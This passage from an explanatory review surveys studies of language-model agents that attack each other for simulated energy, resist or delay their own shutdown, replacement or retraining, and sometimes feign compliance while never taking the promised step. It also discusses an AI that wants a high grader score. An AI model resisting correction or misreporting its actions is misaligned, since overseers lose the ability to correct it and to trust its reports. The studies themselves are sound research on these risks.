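In the simplest task, each model had to keep one internal level near a target by choosing how much to eat at each step, while the level also changed randomly by between −5 and +3. The model earned a point for each unit it ate. There was no penalty within 10 units of the target, but outside that band it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

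When they had to keep two independent levels near their targets, both models often began well but then let one level rise far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began eating more and more of the second resource at about step 31, usually five units more than the time before. At step 99 it ate 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above its target. It earned 325 points for eating and lost 109,840 for exceeding the target.

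The loss means that the model was not exploiting a loophole in its rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that it may have been continuing the pattern of its own recent answers or falling back on a habit of maximising, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. In a task with diminishing returns, the models tended to put everything into one of two objectives. A hint in favour of balance helped but did not solve the problem.

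Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked these examples by reading the logs and give no overall failure rate. Both models date from 2024, so current models may not fail in this way. But the result exposes a gap in the argument for bounded objectives. The prompt clearly stated multiple bounded objectives, yet in these examples the models showed none of the behaviour that such objectives are supposed to produce.

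### Language models that can run out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a simulated world where agents lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. They explained the rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive. In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They could share energy or kill each other to take it. In another, the experimenters told an agent to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or across poison that they said would soon kill it.

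| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for treasure by the safe path | Went for treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
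| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models absorbed survival habits from human writing. That is plausible, but the models behaved too differently to suggest a single instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy half the time and always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, shared its energy in 83% of trials, and usually refused to enter the poison. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per figure. One different result would therefore change a figure by about 17 points. Adding a sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%.

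Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself cost energy. Each time a model generates text, it pays

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A model with 9 billion parameters that produces 2,000 tokens pays 90 units of energy, and one with 4 billion pays 60. A correct answer to an easy question earns 200. An agent that reaches zero shuts down until another agent donates some energy.

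Hansen and colleagues told all five agents that survival was their primary motivation, then told them to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. Agents that worked for the group donated energy to revive others, and sometimes shut themselves down by doing so. Changing the stated goal was therefore enough to make some agents give up their own survival, at least among the small models in this study.

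In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), the threat is to the agent's position instead of its energy. The agent learns that its company will dismiss it after further losses. The paper links the risky behaviour that can follow to a self-preservation trait in the model, and suggests that developers could detect and reduce this behaviour using a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait.

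Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 15 models from six developers and 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement, and the agent has tools to carry the decision out. Zhang and colleagues count it as self-preservation if the agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever reason it gives.

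This happened in 26.4% of episodes. The rate was 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, a later model from the same developer, so newer models are not necessarily worse. In 70% of the cases with self-preservation, the person never got the outcome they needed. In 43%, the agent appeared to obey in the conversation, but according to the log it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

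The scenarios deliberately put pressure on the agents, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Comparisons between scenarios are more informative. When the agent faced a restriction instead of deletion, self-preservation blocked the outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. This was the only change that reduced cases where agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced cases where agents said they were protecting their task. Like the greenhouse controller, an agent can resist the switch to protect its work, without any concern for itself.

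### Whether anything is bad for a system without a body

None of this research shows that shutdown is bad for a language model. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by behaviour, make no claim about intent, and attribute the incentive for it to the system's objective rather than a survival instinct. They add that a system that only plays a character with such an instinct can still do real harm once it has tools. Hansen and colleagues use "survival" as an analogy and don't mean to imply that their agents are alive. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that autonomous agents may come to act as "quasi-biological entities" with interests of their own, but they leave open whether their agents have real goals or are matching patterns.

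*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* treats embodiment as a matter of degree. An ordinary simulated agent is slightly embodied, because what happens to it affects its later behaviour. Living organisms are at the other extreme, because the physical world can alter any part of them. On this view, a language model whose "energy" is a number in its instructions has very little at stake, because reaching zero damages nothing that the model uses to sense or act. A robot whose eyesight failed as its battery drained would have more at stake. Organisational theories of function would probably also require the robot to maintain the parts that keep it running.

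Developers may have to decide how to treat an AI's apparent wants before anyone knows whether those wants matter to the AI. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended wants when this is easy to do. Its main example is an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work. Wanting the score itself, rather than what it is meant to measure, is usually considered a fault in an objective, but here it makes the want easy to satisfy. The proposal applies only while the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously, and only if satisfying the want doesn't make the AI much less useful or risk giving it larger ambitions.
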